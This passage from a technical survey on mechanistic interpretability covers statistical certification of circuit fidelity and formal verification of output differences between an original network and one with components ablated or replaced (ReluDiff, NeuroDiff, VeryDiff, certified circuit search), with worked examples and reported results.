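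The method does not work for the maximum, because random draws can miss rare pairs, just as random tests could miss the narrow tent. If a fraction q of all pairs have a divergence above some value, n random draws miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For any n, this is close to 1 if q is small enough, so no sample size is large enough to guarantee a bound on the maximum without further assumptions. KL divergence also has no upper limit that could serve as a bound. For the original indirect-object pairs, the 99.99th percentile is 5.34 and the largest observed value is 8.83, so even a very high percentile may be far below the maximum.

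Assuming a finite list of inputs with known probabilities would help. Hanna and colleagues generated their prompts from 120 nouns and 768 start years, which makes 92,160 possible prompts. In the original pairing, the clean prompt determines the corrupted one, so there are also 92,160 pairs. If uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled uniformly from this full list, a million draws had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of missing the worst pair, so the maximum of 0.60 is almost certainly exact. Testing every pair once would establish the maximum with certainty, using less than a tenth of the computation.

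Continuous regions have no such list. In the image classifiers that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* studied, circuits accepted by testing sampled inputs were much less robust across the surrounding region than circuits accepted by proof.

### Averages with valid error margins

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers seldom report any uncertainty for circuit results. Asiaee proposes a remedy in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which covers averages instead of percentiles. With D for the stated distribution of inputs, Π for that of interventions and Y for the score, the target is

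θ = E[ Y(X, I) ],  with X drawn from D and I from Π

For a simplified network, Y can be 1 for each disagreement in an interchange test and 0 otherwise. One minus θ is then the interchange agreement, which Asiaee here calls fidelity. For patching, Y is the share of the lost performance that a patch restores. If g is the logit difference, this is

(g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

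with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If we set Y to 1 whenever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold, θ is the share of cases above the threshold, and an upper limit of 1 per cent on θ means that the 99th percentile is no higher than the threshold.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample average within ε of θ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

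n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is ln(40)/0.005 = 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, which rounds up to the 738 tests. Testing several components requires more tests for each one, because every added component is another chance to be wrong. To cover all 156 components of GPT-2 small at once, we can divide δ by 156, which gives 1,748 tests per component.

The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Each check is another chance to stop on a misleading average, so the probability of error can rise well above 5 per cent. Asiaee's simplest solution is to allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test. These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the intervals are valid at every point simultaneously. But reaching a margin of 0.05 then takes 4,172 tests instead of 738.

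A second solution usually needs far fewer tests. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is not some value m. If it is m, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. As soon as the money reaches 20 units, we can therefore rule out m with 95 per cent confidence, no matter how often we check. Suppose two networks always agree, and we want to rule out a disagreement rate of 10 per cent. Asiaee lets the gambler stake at most half of the money for each unit of difference between the score and m. With the largest bet allowed, each agreement multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, so it passes 20 units after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiment with identical networks, this method took 64 tests because the first bets are smaller, while the simpler method took 889.

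On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their clean activations during runs on corrupted prompts. Each circuit's average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.070 with the simpler method and 0.005 with betting. With betting, it took 102 tests to certify that the 13-head circuit's average recovery is at least 0.90, and 357 to certify at least 0.95. For the three-head circuit, it took 110 and 840 tests.

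These results are compatible with serious failures on individual prompts. If recovery averages exactly 0.95, up to 5 per cent of the tests could recover nothing, or up to 10 per cent could recover no more than half. Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 also hides some of the failures that a worst-case search is meant to find, because a patch that makes the output much worse scores the same as one that has no effect. Asiaee defends the limit by arguing that extreme values may come from unnatural interventions rather than meaningful causal effects. That may be true of some swaps, but the prompt about a necklace given to Stephen is an ordinary one from the original task.

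### How the intervention distribution changes the result

The digit network has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee shrank this layer with affine substitutes or variance-based pruning and ran interchange tests on the result. The table gives the fidelity for two probabilities of swapping each remaining unit:

| Units kept | Affine, 10% swapped | Variance, 10% swapped | Affine, 50% swapped | Variance, 50% swapped |
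|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.929 | 0.633 | 0.462 | 0.364 |
| 128 | 0.956 | 0.917 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
| 256 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.559 | 0.689 |

Every network in the table except one has a certified fidelity of at least 0.90 with 10 per cent swapped, but none does with 50 per cent swapped. With 128 units kept, affine substitutes do better than the other method under mild swaps, but under heavy swaps the difference between the methods is only 0.01, much smaller than the margin of 0.046.

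The choice of distance also matters more under heavy swaps. When Asiaee swapped at most 20 per cent of the units, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99 whether the score was disagreement, a capped KL divergence or a capped squared distance, and the intervals overlapped. At 50 per cent, fidelity was 0.674 with disagreement and 0.578 with KL divergence, and their intervals did not overlap. A certificate therefore applies only to the distributions and distance the researcher chose, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions. A certificate also does not establish whether the score captures the causal structure the researcher cares about.

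### Steering the search towards failures

Once a few failures turn up, it is natural to test more cases like them, but a plain average of those tests would then overstate how common failures are. Asiaee corrects for this with weights. Some tests come from the original distribution Π and the rest from a distribution q̃ that favours likely failures:

q = (1 − α)·Π + α·q̃

Weighting each score Y by w = Π(I)/q(I) makes the average of w·Y an unbiased estimate of the mean score under the original distribution Π. No weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), because q(I) is always at least (1 − α)Π(I).

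For example, suppose 1 per cent of interventions cause a failure, and we set α to 0.5 and choose a q̃ that contains only those interventions. Failures then make up 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 50.5 per cent of the tests. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.0198, so the weighted average is 0.505 × 0.0198 = 0.01, the correct rate. The researcher may change q̃ in response to earlier results, but must choose it before seeing the next score.

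In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test, the corrupted prompt serves as the intervention, so a steered search could return to the docstring function with "file" among its arguments. Asiaee's theorem applies to a search that steers only the interventions and draws the inputs at random, so it doesn't directly cover one that favours clean prompts about necklaces. The same kind of weighting would work for inputs if their original probabilities were known.

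Steering did not reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Showing that one digit network had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling, 118 with steering that learned from earlier failures and 201 with steering that followed a fixed rule. Showing that another had a fidelity of at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling, 3,800 with learned steering and 1,708 with the fixed rule. Each median comes from only five runs, and learned steering needed fewer tests than random sampling in three of the five runs on the first network. About 45 per cent of tests on that network failed, so failures were easy to find by random sampling.

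Steering should help more when failures are rare. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses the same principle, called importance sampling, to estimate the probability that a language model produces a particular rare output. That estimate requires weighting the samples to correct for the steering. Maximal influence needs no such weights, because the change in output on any failing input is a lower bound on the maximum, however unlikely random sampling was to find that input.

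## Bounding the output difference between two similar networks

Establishing an upper bound on maximal influence over a continuous region requires a proof, which programs called verifiers can construct. A verifier takes the original network f, the modified network g and a box of inputs, defined by a range for each input number. It then tries to prove that g(x) − f(x) stays between −ε and ε for every x in the box. If it succeeds, ε is a certified upper bound on the maximal influence over that box.

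Most work on bounding the output difference between two networks comes from outside interpretability. Engineers who compress a network to run on cheaper hardware want a guarantee that it still behaves like the original, which a test set cannot provide.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries ranges through the network layer by layer. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. Subtraction gives

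[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

because the first number might be at its lowest while the second is at its highest.

Suppose the second unit of the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) is set to zero, with x from 0 to 2. The first unit lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the original output lies in [0, 2] − 2·[0, 1] = [−2, 2]. The modified output lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting the original interval from the modified one gives [0 − 2, 2 − (−2)] = [−2, 4]. The true difference is 2·ReLU(x − 1), which ranges from 0 to 2, so the bound of 4 is twice the maximal influence.

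Part of the error comes from the range [−2, 2], which allows the first unit to be 0 while the second is 1, although no single x produces both. Exact ranges would not remove all of the error. They are [0, 1] for the original network and [0, 2] for the modified one, and subtracting the first from the second gives [−1, 2], which still includes impossible negative values. These appear because subtracting the ranges allows the two networks to have different inputs, when in fact they receive the same one. Even if we compare the original network with itself, exact ranges give a difference of [−1, 1], when the true difference is 0.

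Choosing different weights for the same function can narrow the range that interval analysis computes, but only up to a point. With one input and one hidden layer, the output is a constant plus multiples of units that each only rise or only fall as x grows. The width of the computed range is the sum of the absolute changes in these terms, so the width over [0, 2] equals the width over [0, 1] plus the width over [1, 2]. The tent rises by 1 on one half and falls by 1 on the other, so the computed width is at least 2 for any choice of weights, while the true range has a width of 1. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(x − 1) computes the same tent and reaches this minimum. For a zigzag that crosses between 0 and 1 a hundred times, the computed width is at least 100. Extra layers do not remove the problem entirely. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just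 three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

### Linear relaxation

We can preserve some of the connection to the input by bounding each unit with linear functions of x instead of numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit runs from l to u. If the range does not cross zero, the unit is linear and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and we use

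αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α is any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Carrying these lines through the network gives one linear function below the output and one above it. To turn a linear function a·x + c into a number, suppose each input can move by r from the centre x₀ of the box. The largest value is then a·x₀ + c + r·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for other shapes of region.

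In the two-unit network, the second unit has z = x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The unit's output is therefore at least α(x − 1) and at most x/2, so y lies between 0 and x − 2α(x − 1). With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound reaches 2. With α = ½, it is 1 everywhere, which gives the exact range [0, 1]. The verifier α-CROWN tunes slopes like α by gradient steps to tighten the final bound.

Linear bounds also allow some cancellation between the two networks. The modified output is x, and with α = 0 the original lies between 0 and x, so the difference also lies between 0 and x, which gives the exact range of [0, 2]. The cancellation works here because no unit is unstable in both networks. If both networks contain the unit ReLU(x − 1) and we relax each copy separately, the upper bound on their difference is x/2 − α(x − 1). The best slope, α = ½, gives a bound of 0.5, although the true difference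 is always 0. In a deep network, such errors can arise at every unstable unit the networks share, and later weights multiply them.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into parts. Duan and colleagues do this either by cutting the range of one input in two or by treating the "on" and "off" cases of an unstable unit separately. Each part has smaller ranges or fewer unstable units, so its bound is usually tighter, and the largest bound among the parts holds for the whole box. Splitting stops when every part has a bound below ε or when a tested input produces a difference larger than ε. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned slopes with splits on units. The β stands for multipliers that incorporate the condition of each split into the linear bounds. To compare two networks with it, researchers merge them into one network,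 called a siamese encoding, that computes g − f from a shared input.

Splitting can take a lot of computation. If we cut the domain of the two-unit network into pieces of width w, with one cut at x = 1, and subtract separate intervals on each piece, we get [−w, 2 + w]. Getting within 0.01 of the true maximum takes 200 pieces, and at the same resolution the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting on units avoids this growth, but k unstable units can require up to 2ᵏ cases.

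Probably no method always avoids such growth. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every pair of networks. They prove that finding an input that two networks classify differently is equally hard.

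The problem stays hard if only one unit changes. If the single output of a ReLU network N is passed through one more ReLU unit, replacing that unit with zero changes the output by ReLU(N(x)). The unit's maximal influence is therefore above zero exactly when N is positive for some input, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. Approximating the maximum within a fixed factor is also hard. For example, an upper bound guaranteed to be at most a thousand times the true maximum would be zero exactly when the maximum is zero, so computing it would reveal whether N is ever positive. These are worst-case results, and verifiers solve many practical problems quickly.

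### Tracking the difference

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced a method that computes ranges for the difference between the two networks at every unit, in addition to each network's own ranges. Suppose a unit has output h in f and h′ in g, and feeds the next layer with weight w in f and w′ in g. The difference it passes on is

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The first term scales the difference that has built up so far, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Both terms are zero for two identical networks, so a single pass proves that the outputs are equal. ReluDiff did this in less than a second. On the merged network, the older verifier ReluVal timed out after several hours, and another verifier, DeepPoly, could not prove the outputs equal.

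In the two-unit network, the first unit has a difference of 0. Replacing the second unit's output, which lies in [0, 1], with zero gives a difference in [−1, 0]. Multiplying this interval by the output weight of −2 gives [0, 2], and this bound is exact without splitting.

Each unit in a pair can be always on, always off or unstable, which makes nine cases. If both are off, the difference is 0, and if both are on, it passes through unchanged. If only one is off, the difference is the other unit's output, with a plus or minus sign. In the other three cases, where at least one unit is unstable and neither is always off, the difference can be bounded because ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n) always lies between 0 and d. A ReLU can therefore shrink a difference but never enlarge or reverse it. If the inputs of the two units differ by at most 0.1, so do their outputs, even if the inputs range over hundreds.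 ReluDiff uses a looser upper bound when both units are unstable and the difference can have either sign, because Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter one when they submitted the paper.

When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of one input. It chooses the input with the largest product of range width and a bound on how fast g − f changes with that input. In one of the paper's examples, the first input has a range of width 1.5 and a slope of 1.1 in f, but it changes g − f by only 0.1 per unit. The second has a range of width 1, a slope of at most 0.5 in f, and a slope of up to 1 in g − f. ReluDiff therefore splits the second input, although a method designed for single networks would split the first.

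Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks. Forty-five advise pilots on avoiding collisions and have 300 hidden units each. Three classify handwritten digits, the largest with 4,096 hidden units, and one recognizes human activities from phone sensors. In each case, g was a copy of f with its weights cut from 32 to 16 bits. With 30 minutes per problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, compared with 413 for ReluVal and 322 for DeepPoly. Checking one property on 42 of the collision networks took ReluDiff under 50 seconds in total and ReluVal more than six hours. ReluDiff checked about 66 thousand subregions, and ReluVal over 66 million. ReluDiff did worse on the largest digit network, where it proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could vary by 3 grey levels out of 255.

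### Relaxing the difference itself

At many unstable units, ReluDiff replaces the difference with plain numbers and so loses its connection to the input. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, apply linear relaxation to the difference itself. If the difference d before the ReLU runs from l to u, with l < 0 < u, then the difference after it lies between

l(u − d)/(u − l)  and  u(d − l)/(u − l)

When l = −u, the gap between these lines is u, half the gap between the constants −u and u. NeuroDiff also introduces new variables for the differences at some unstable units in early layers. If such a difference reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, its error can then partly cancel. The effect of each step is visible in a small network from the paper, with two inputs and four hidden units, when g has the weights of f rounded to whole numbers:

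| Method | Range for the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate linear bounds, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Linear relaxation of the difference | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Relaxation and a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Paulsen and Wang tightened ε from 0.05 to 0.01 on the collision networks. NeuroDiff then proved 138 of 143 properties, and an improved version of ReluDiff proved 91. On the largest digit network, with 24 randomly chosen pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties and the improved ReluDiff proved 1. NeuroDiff's two techniques, relaxation and new variables, tighten the bound much more together than separately. When every pixel could vary by 8 grey levels, the average bound after one pass was 3.80 for the improved ReluDiff, 2.39 with relaxation alone, 3.77 with new variables alone and 1.30 with both.

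### When only one component changes

Both tools require two networks with the same layers, so that each unit has a counterpart. Ablation meets this requirement because, as Paulsen and Wang point out, setting all of a unit's incoming weights to zero removes it. If the unit has a bias, that must be set to zero too. We can implement a constant or affine substitute by changing the next layer's weights and biases, as in pruning. A transcoder is harder to accommodate because its features have no counterparts among the original neurons.

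The calculation is simpler than for a compressed network, where nearly every weight adds some new difference. Before the replaced component, the difference between the two networks is zero. After it, the weights are identical, so the term (w′ − w)h vanishes and only w(h′ − h) remains.

However, the difference starts out much larger in ablation than in compression. Cutting a weight to 16 bits normally changes it by no more than about 0.1 per cent, while zeroing a unit creates a difference as large as its whole activation. More of the later units can then be on in one network and off in the other, which reduces the advantage of tracking the difference over tracking the two outputs separately. The results for compressed networks therefore probably overstate how well these tools would do on ablations.

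Pruned networks are a closer match. Teuber and colleagues tested them with a tool called VeryDiff, which represents each value as

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

where c and the gᵢ are known numbers and each eᵢ is an unknown between −1 and 1. A set of values in this form is a zonotope. Some unknowns stand for the inputs and others for the error at each relaxed unit. The two networks and their difference share these unknowns, so common terms cancel exactly.

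VeryDiff proved 150 properties of the collision networks, and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 and α,β-CROWN proved 175. On collision problems that both solved, VeryDiff had a median speed-up of 15 times over α,β-CROWN. In a separate comparison on digit networks, VeryDiff proved 457 properties and NeuroDiff proved 410. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many digit properties when it tracked the difference between the two networks as when it didn't, so much of the gain comes from this feature. But α,β-CROWN was better at finding inputs that violate a property. It found 110 on the digit networks, and VeryDiff found 62. These inputs give lower bounds on the maximal influence, so it makes sense to use both tools.

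### From a bound to the same answer

Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class, since the original network's top two logits are nearly tied on some inputs. They therefore consider only inputs on which the original network has a confidence of at least δ. Its highest logit then exceeds every other by at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ))

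At 90 per cent confidence, this margin is ln 9, or about 2.197. As in the theorem on interchange agreement, the answer cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. A certified bound of 1.09 on the change in each logit would therefore prove that replacing the component never changes an answer given with at least 90 per cent confidence. On networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this type and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

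Newer methods also change where to split. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on whether the difference at a unit is positive or negative. The difference after a ReLU lies between 0 and d, the difference before it. These bounds are linear once the sign of d is fixed, whereas a single linear relaxation covering both signs also includes values outside them. This split solved more problems than splitting on individual units in tests that compared one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to the same task.

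### Larger networks and transformers

The largest networks in this line of work come from research on encryption. Some encryption schemes allow a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers but not to compute a ReLU, so engineers replace every activation function with a polynomial. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) proves a bound on how much this can change the output over the whole input space, for networks with up to 10,300 neurons. It extends VeryDiff to include the polynomial's largest error in the bound on the difference at each activation.

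A polynomial approximation is accurate only within a chosen range and can grow very large outside it. Engineers usually estimate the range from sample data. In one image classifier designed this way, Kern and colleagues used small rotations and noise to push 46.7 per cent of test images outside the range, which can corrupt the output. When they computed the ranges with α-CROWN instead, no input could fall outside them.

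The certified bounds on the output difference vary widely:

| Network | Activation | Output range on sample data | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | GELU | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | ReLU | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 |
| Photographs, larger network | GELU | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 |
| Photographs, larger network | ReLU | −13.3 to 16.4 | 111.40 |
| Wear of aircraft parts, 10,300 neurons | GELU | 0.4 to 615.8 | 9.28 |

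GELU networks do better because polynomials approximate a smooth curve more closely than one with a corner. The bound of 111.40 is more than three times the width of the sampled output range, so it is useless as a guarantee. It is probably also far above the true maximum, since the replacement only changed accuracy from 76.30 to 76.31 per cent. Kern and colleagues expect loose bounds on deeper networks too.

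Most proofs of this kind also assume exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a property proved for the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one.

None of these difference-tracking tools has produced a bound for a transformer. The identity for a changed weight also applies to a product of two activations, a′b′ − ab = a′(b′ − b) + (a′ − a)b. But a weight is a known number, while in attention both factors are known only as ranges, so the bound on each factor's difference is multiplied by the other factor's range, which can be wide. In 2024, Shi and colleagues extended the branch and bound of the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN to other nonlinear operations, including the multiplications in small vision transformers. Merging two transformers into one network for such a verifier would bring back the looseness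 that difference tracking was designed to avoid. Size is another obstacle, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, more than three times as many as the largest network above, and computes all of them at every position in the text.

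## Finding circuits that are certified over a whole region of inputs

A circuit and the values that replace everything outside it form a second network, so a verifier can bound the difference between its output and the original network's. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan do this while searching for the circuit. Their algorithm removes a component only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the output stays within a tolerance δ over a whole region of inputs. The finished circuit therefore has a certified bound on the maximal influence of everything outside it.

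### Two guarantees

Write f_C(z; α) for the output when the circuit C runs on the input z while we hold the components outside C at the values α. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

|f_C(z; α) − f(z)| ≤ δ  for every z in Z

The maximal influence of the removed components over Z is at most δ when α replaces them. Here α is a fixed choice, such as zero for every removed component, and Z usually consists of small boxes around a few reference inputs.

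For the other guarantee, the input stays fixed and the substituted values vary. The circuit is patching-robust if, at each reference input x,

|f_C(x; α) − f(x)| ≤ δ  for every α in H(Z)

where H(Z) contains every combination of values that the removed components take when the full network runs on an input from Z. This bounds the variant of maximal influence in which the patched-in value varies, but only at a few inputs.

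Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, we can remove the second unit from the network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) and consider the region from 1.5 to 2, with x = 1.75 as the reference. The unit's output ranges from 0.5 to 1 over the region and is 0.75 at the reference. Setting it to zero changes the network's output by between 1 and 2, but patching in values from the region changes the network's output at the reference by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the circuit is therefore patching-robust but not input-robust. If we instead hold the unit at 0.75 and use x = 2 as the reference, the circuit is input-robust but not patching-robust.

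Patching-robustness becomes easier to satisfy as the region shrinks. If the region contains only the reference input, the patched values equal the normal ones, and even a circuit with no components passes.

### One query to a verifier

A general-purpose verifier checks whether a single network's output can meet a forbidden condition, so Hadad and colleagues merge copies of the network into one using a siamese encoding.

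For input-robustness, both copies receive the same input z from the region. One copy is the full network, and the other uses the constants α in place of the removed components. The joint network outputs both sets of logits, which must not differ by more than δ.

For patching-robustness, the full copy runs on z, which can vary over the region, while the circuit copy runs on the fixed reference x. Extra connections carry the activations of the removed components from the full copy to the matching places in the circuit copy, so the verifier considers only values that the network can produce together. The correct output f(x) is a single value, so it is computed beforehand. Checking both guarantees at once takes three copies: the full network and the circuit, which share an input, and a second full network that supplies the patched values.

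### Removing components one at a time

The search starts with the whole network, which trivially agrees with itself, and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. For each component, the verifier checks whether the circuit would still meet the guarantee if that component were removed. If the verifier proves that it would, the component is permanently removed. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the component stays. A pass takes one query per component, and the final circuit is certified because the verifier proved that each removal preserved the guarantee.

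The final circuit need not be small, however. The paper's example is a network of six components that receive two binary inputs:

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six components with XOR. The equal pairs cancel, so the output is x₂. Suppose a circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ on every input when the other components are zero. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which such a circuit can be minimal:

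| Form of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | It contains no smaller faithful circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

The full set is only quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ changes nothing. The paper gives v₁ to v₅ as its quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ or v₃ alone leaves an uncancelled x₁, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.

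On this network, the greedy search removes v₆ and then stops with five components left, although one would be enough. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but it doesn't help here, and the computation can grow with the square of the number of components. A faster version uses binary search to decide how many components to remove from the start of the ordering. It needs about six queries for 34 components, but it guarantees only quasi-minimality.

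### When adding a component cannot break a circuit

The search gets stuck because v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked one of its components, c. When the algorithm considered removing c, the circuit without c would have included that smaller circuit. So it would have passed the test, and the algorithm would have removed c.

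Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic under three conditions. First, it must check both guarantees together, combining every input in a region Z with every patch from a region Z′. Second, Z′ must contain Z. Third, the activations reachable from Z′ must be closed under concatenation: if one input in Z′ produces certain values in some components, and another input in Z′ produces certain values in other components, a single input in Z′ must produce all of these values at once. Restoring a component then replaces a patched value with one that was already permitted. The larger circuit can therefore produce only outputs that the smaller one could also produce, so the worst-case change in output cannot increase.

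Without closure, adding a unit to a circuit that passes can make it fail, as the two-unit network shows. Let both regions run from 0 to 2. If we remove both units and patch them from the same input z′, the output is f(z′), which differs from f(x) by at most 1. If we restore the first unit and patch only the second, the output can change by 2. With δ = 1, the empty circuit therefore passes and the circuit containing the first unit fails. The activations aren't closed because no input makes the first unit 0 and the second unit 1. If we allowed such combinations, removing both units could change the output by 3, and the larger circuit would no longer do worse than the empty one.

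The theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks, because they do not satisfy closure. Closure would require a single set of first-layer activations to occur together with every value that a second-layer neuron takes anywhere in Z′. Since the first layer's activations determine the neuron's value, this is possible only if the neuron is constant there. A test can still be monotonic without meeting the theorem's conditions. Letting each removed component independently take any value in a range computed by interval propagation would guarantee monotonicity, because a restored component's value would always lie in its range. But the test would also be stricter, so the circuits would probably be larger.

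### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest possible circuit using blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of components such that any circuit missing all of them fails. Suppose a network needs component a and also needs either b or c, which do the same job. Then {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, and every other blocking set contains one of these two. A circuit passes if it includes at least one member of each, so the smallest circuits are {a, b} and {a, c}.

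If the test is monotonic, the smallest circuit is a minimum hitting set, which is a smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. Finding one is NP-hard, but existing solvers are often fast in practice. Monotonicity also makes it possible to check whether a set is blocking with one query, by removing the set from the full network.

The algorithm tests single components, then pairs, then triples, and after each round computes a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. Any circuit that passes the test must include a member of every blocking set, so the size of the hitting set is a lower bound on the size of the circuit. If the hitting set itself passes the test, no smaller circuit can.

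Without monotonicity, this reasoning fails. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full XOR network breaks it. The algorithm would treat these as five blocking sets and return all five components as the smallest circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

Hadad and colleagues ran the method on 50 images of handwritten digits, using a network with 34 neurons. Such a network has 6,579 sets of up to three neurons, so each image took thousands of queries, which they ran in parallel. No circuit from the greedy search was smaller than the bound, and some matched it. They do not report checking closure, and a match alone doesn't prove that a circuit is the smallest. In the XOR network, for example, both methods give the same wrong answer of five components.

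### Certified circuits with fixed substitutes

The main experiments use four small networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) with layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, or 34 in total, though the paper also gives the total as 31. Two others classify everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway. In the last three, the components are convolutional filters, each of which detects one small pattern across the image, and the fully connected layers always stay in place.

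For each network, Hadad and colleagues searched for at least 100 circuits, each for a batch of three images, with removed components set to zero. In the classifiers, all three images belonged to one class. The sampling version of the greedy search checked the output only on those three images. The certified version covered every input in which no pixel differs by more than ε from one of them. Both compared only the logit of the correct class, or TaxiNet's single output. The verifier then checked the sampled circuits over the same regions:

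| Network | Components | ε | δ | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that passed | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 180 |

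A circuit passed if the verifier proved that the difference stays within δ over the whole region. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of checks that ran out of time. The certified circuits pass in 100 per cent of cases by construction.

Most sampled circuits fail, but the failures may be slight. Greedy removal tends to leave the error close to the tolerance δ, so a tiny change in the input may push it over. The traffic-sign results suggest this often happens. On any usual scale for pixel values, a change of 0.001 is less than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. The region therefore contains no ordinary images apart from the originals, yet 72 per cent of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in it. The certified circuits avoid these failures and have 0.7 more filters on average. A stronger baseline would check more than three images, use a stricter tolerance during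 the search, and look for counterexamples in the region before removing each component.

The results also depend on the choice of output measure. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten digit logits to stay within 4.0, the certified circuits needed 28.1 of the 34 neurons, and 6 per cent of the sampled circuits passed. When they only required the top class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, the certified circuits needed 12.0 neurons, and 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed.

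As the region grows, the certified circuits become too large to explain much. Doubling ε to 0.010 on TaxiNet raised their average size to 7.9 of the 8 filters. On the digits, raising ε from 0.010 to 0.050 increased the average from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits passed.

Hadad and colleagues attribute this growth to additional components that certification requires, but some of those neurons cannot be necessary. Only the correct class's logit counts, so the other nine output neurons don't affect the result, and no circuit needs more than 25 neurons. The verifier probably failed to prove that removing the unnecessary ones was safe. At this size, the 34 queries averaged 50 seconds each, and the limit was 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. The looseness of siamese encodings may also have contributed.

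### Certified circuits with values from a region

In the patching experiment, the removed components took values from a region around the reference image. The certified circuits competed with circuits found by zero ablation and by mean ablation:

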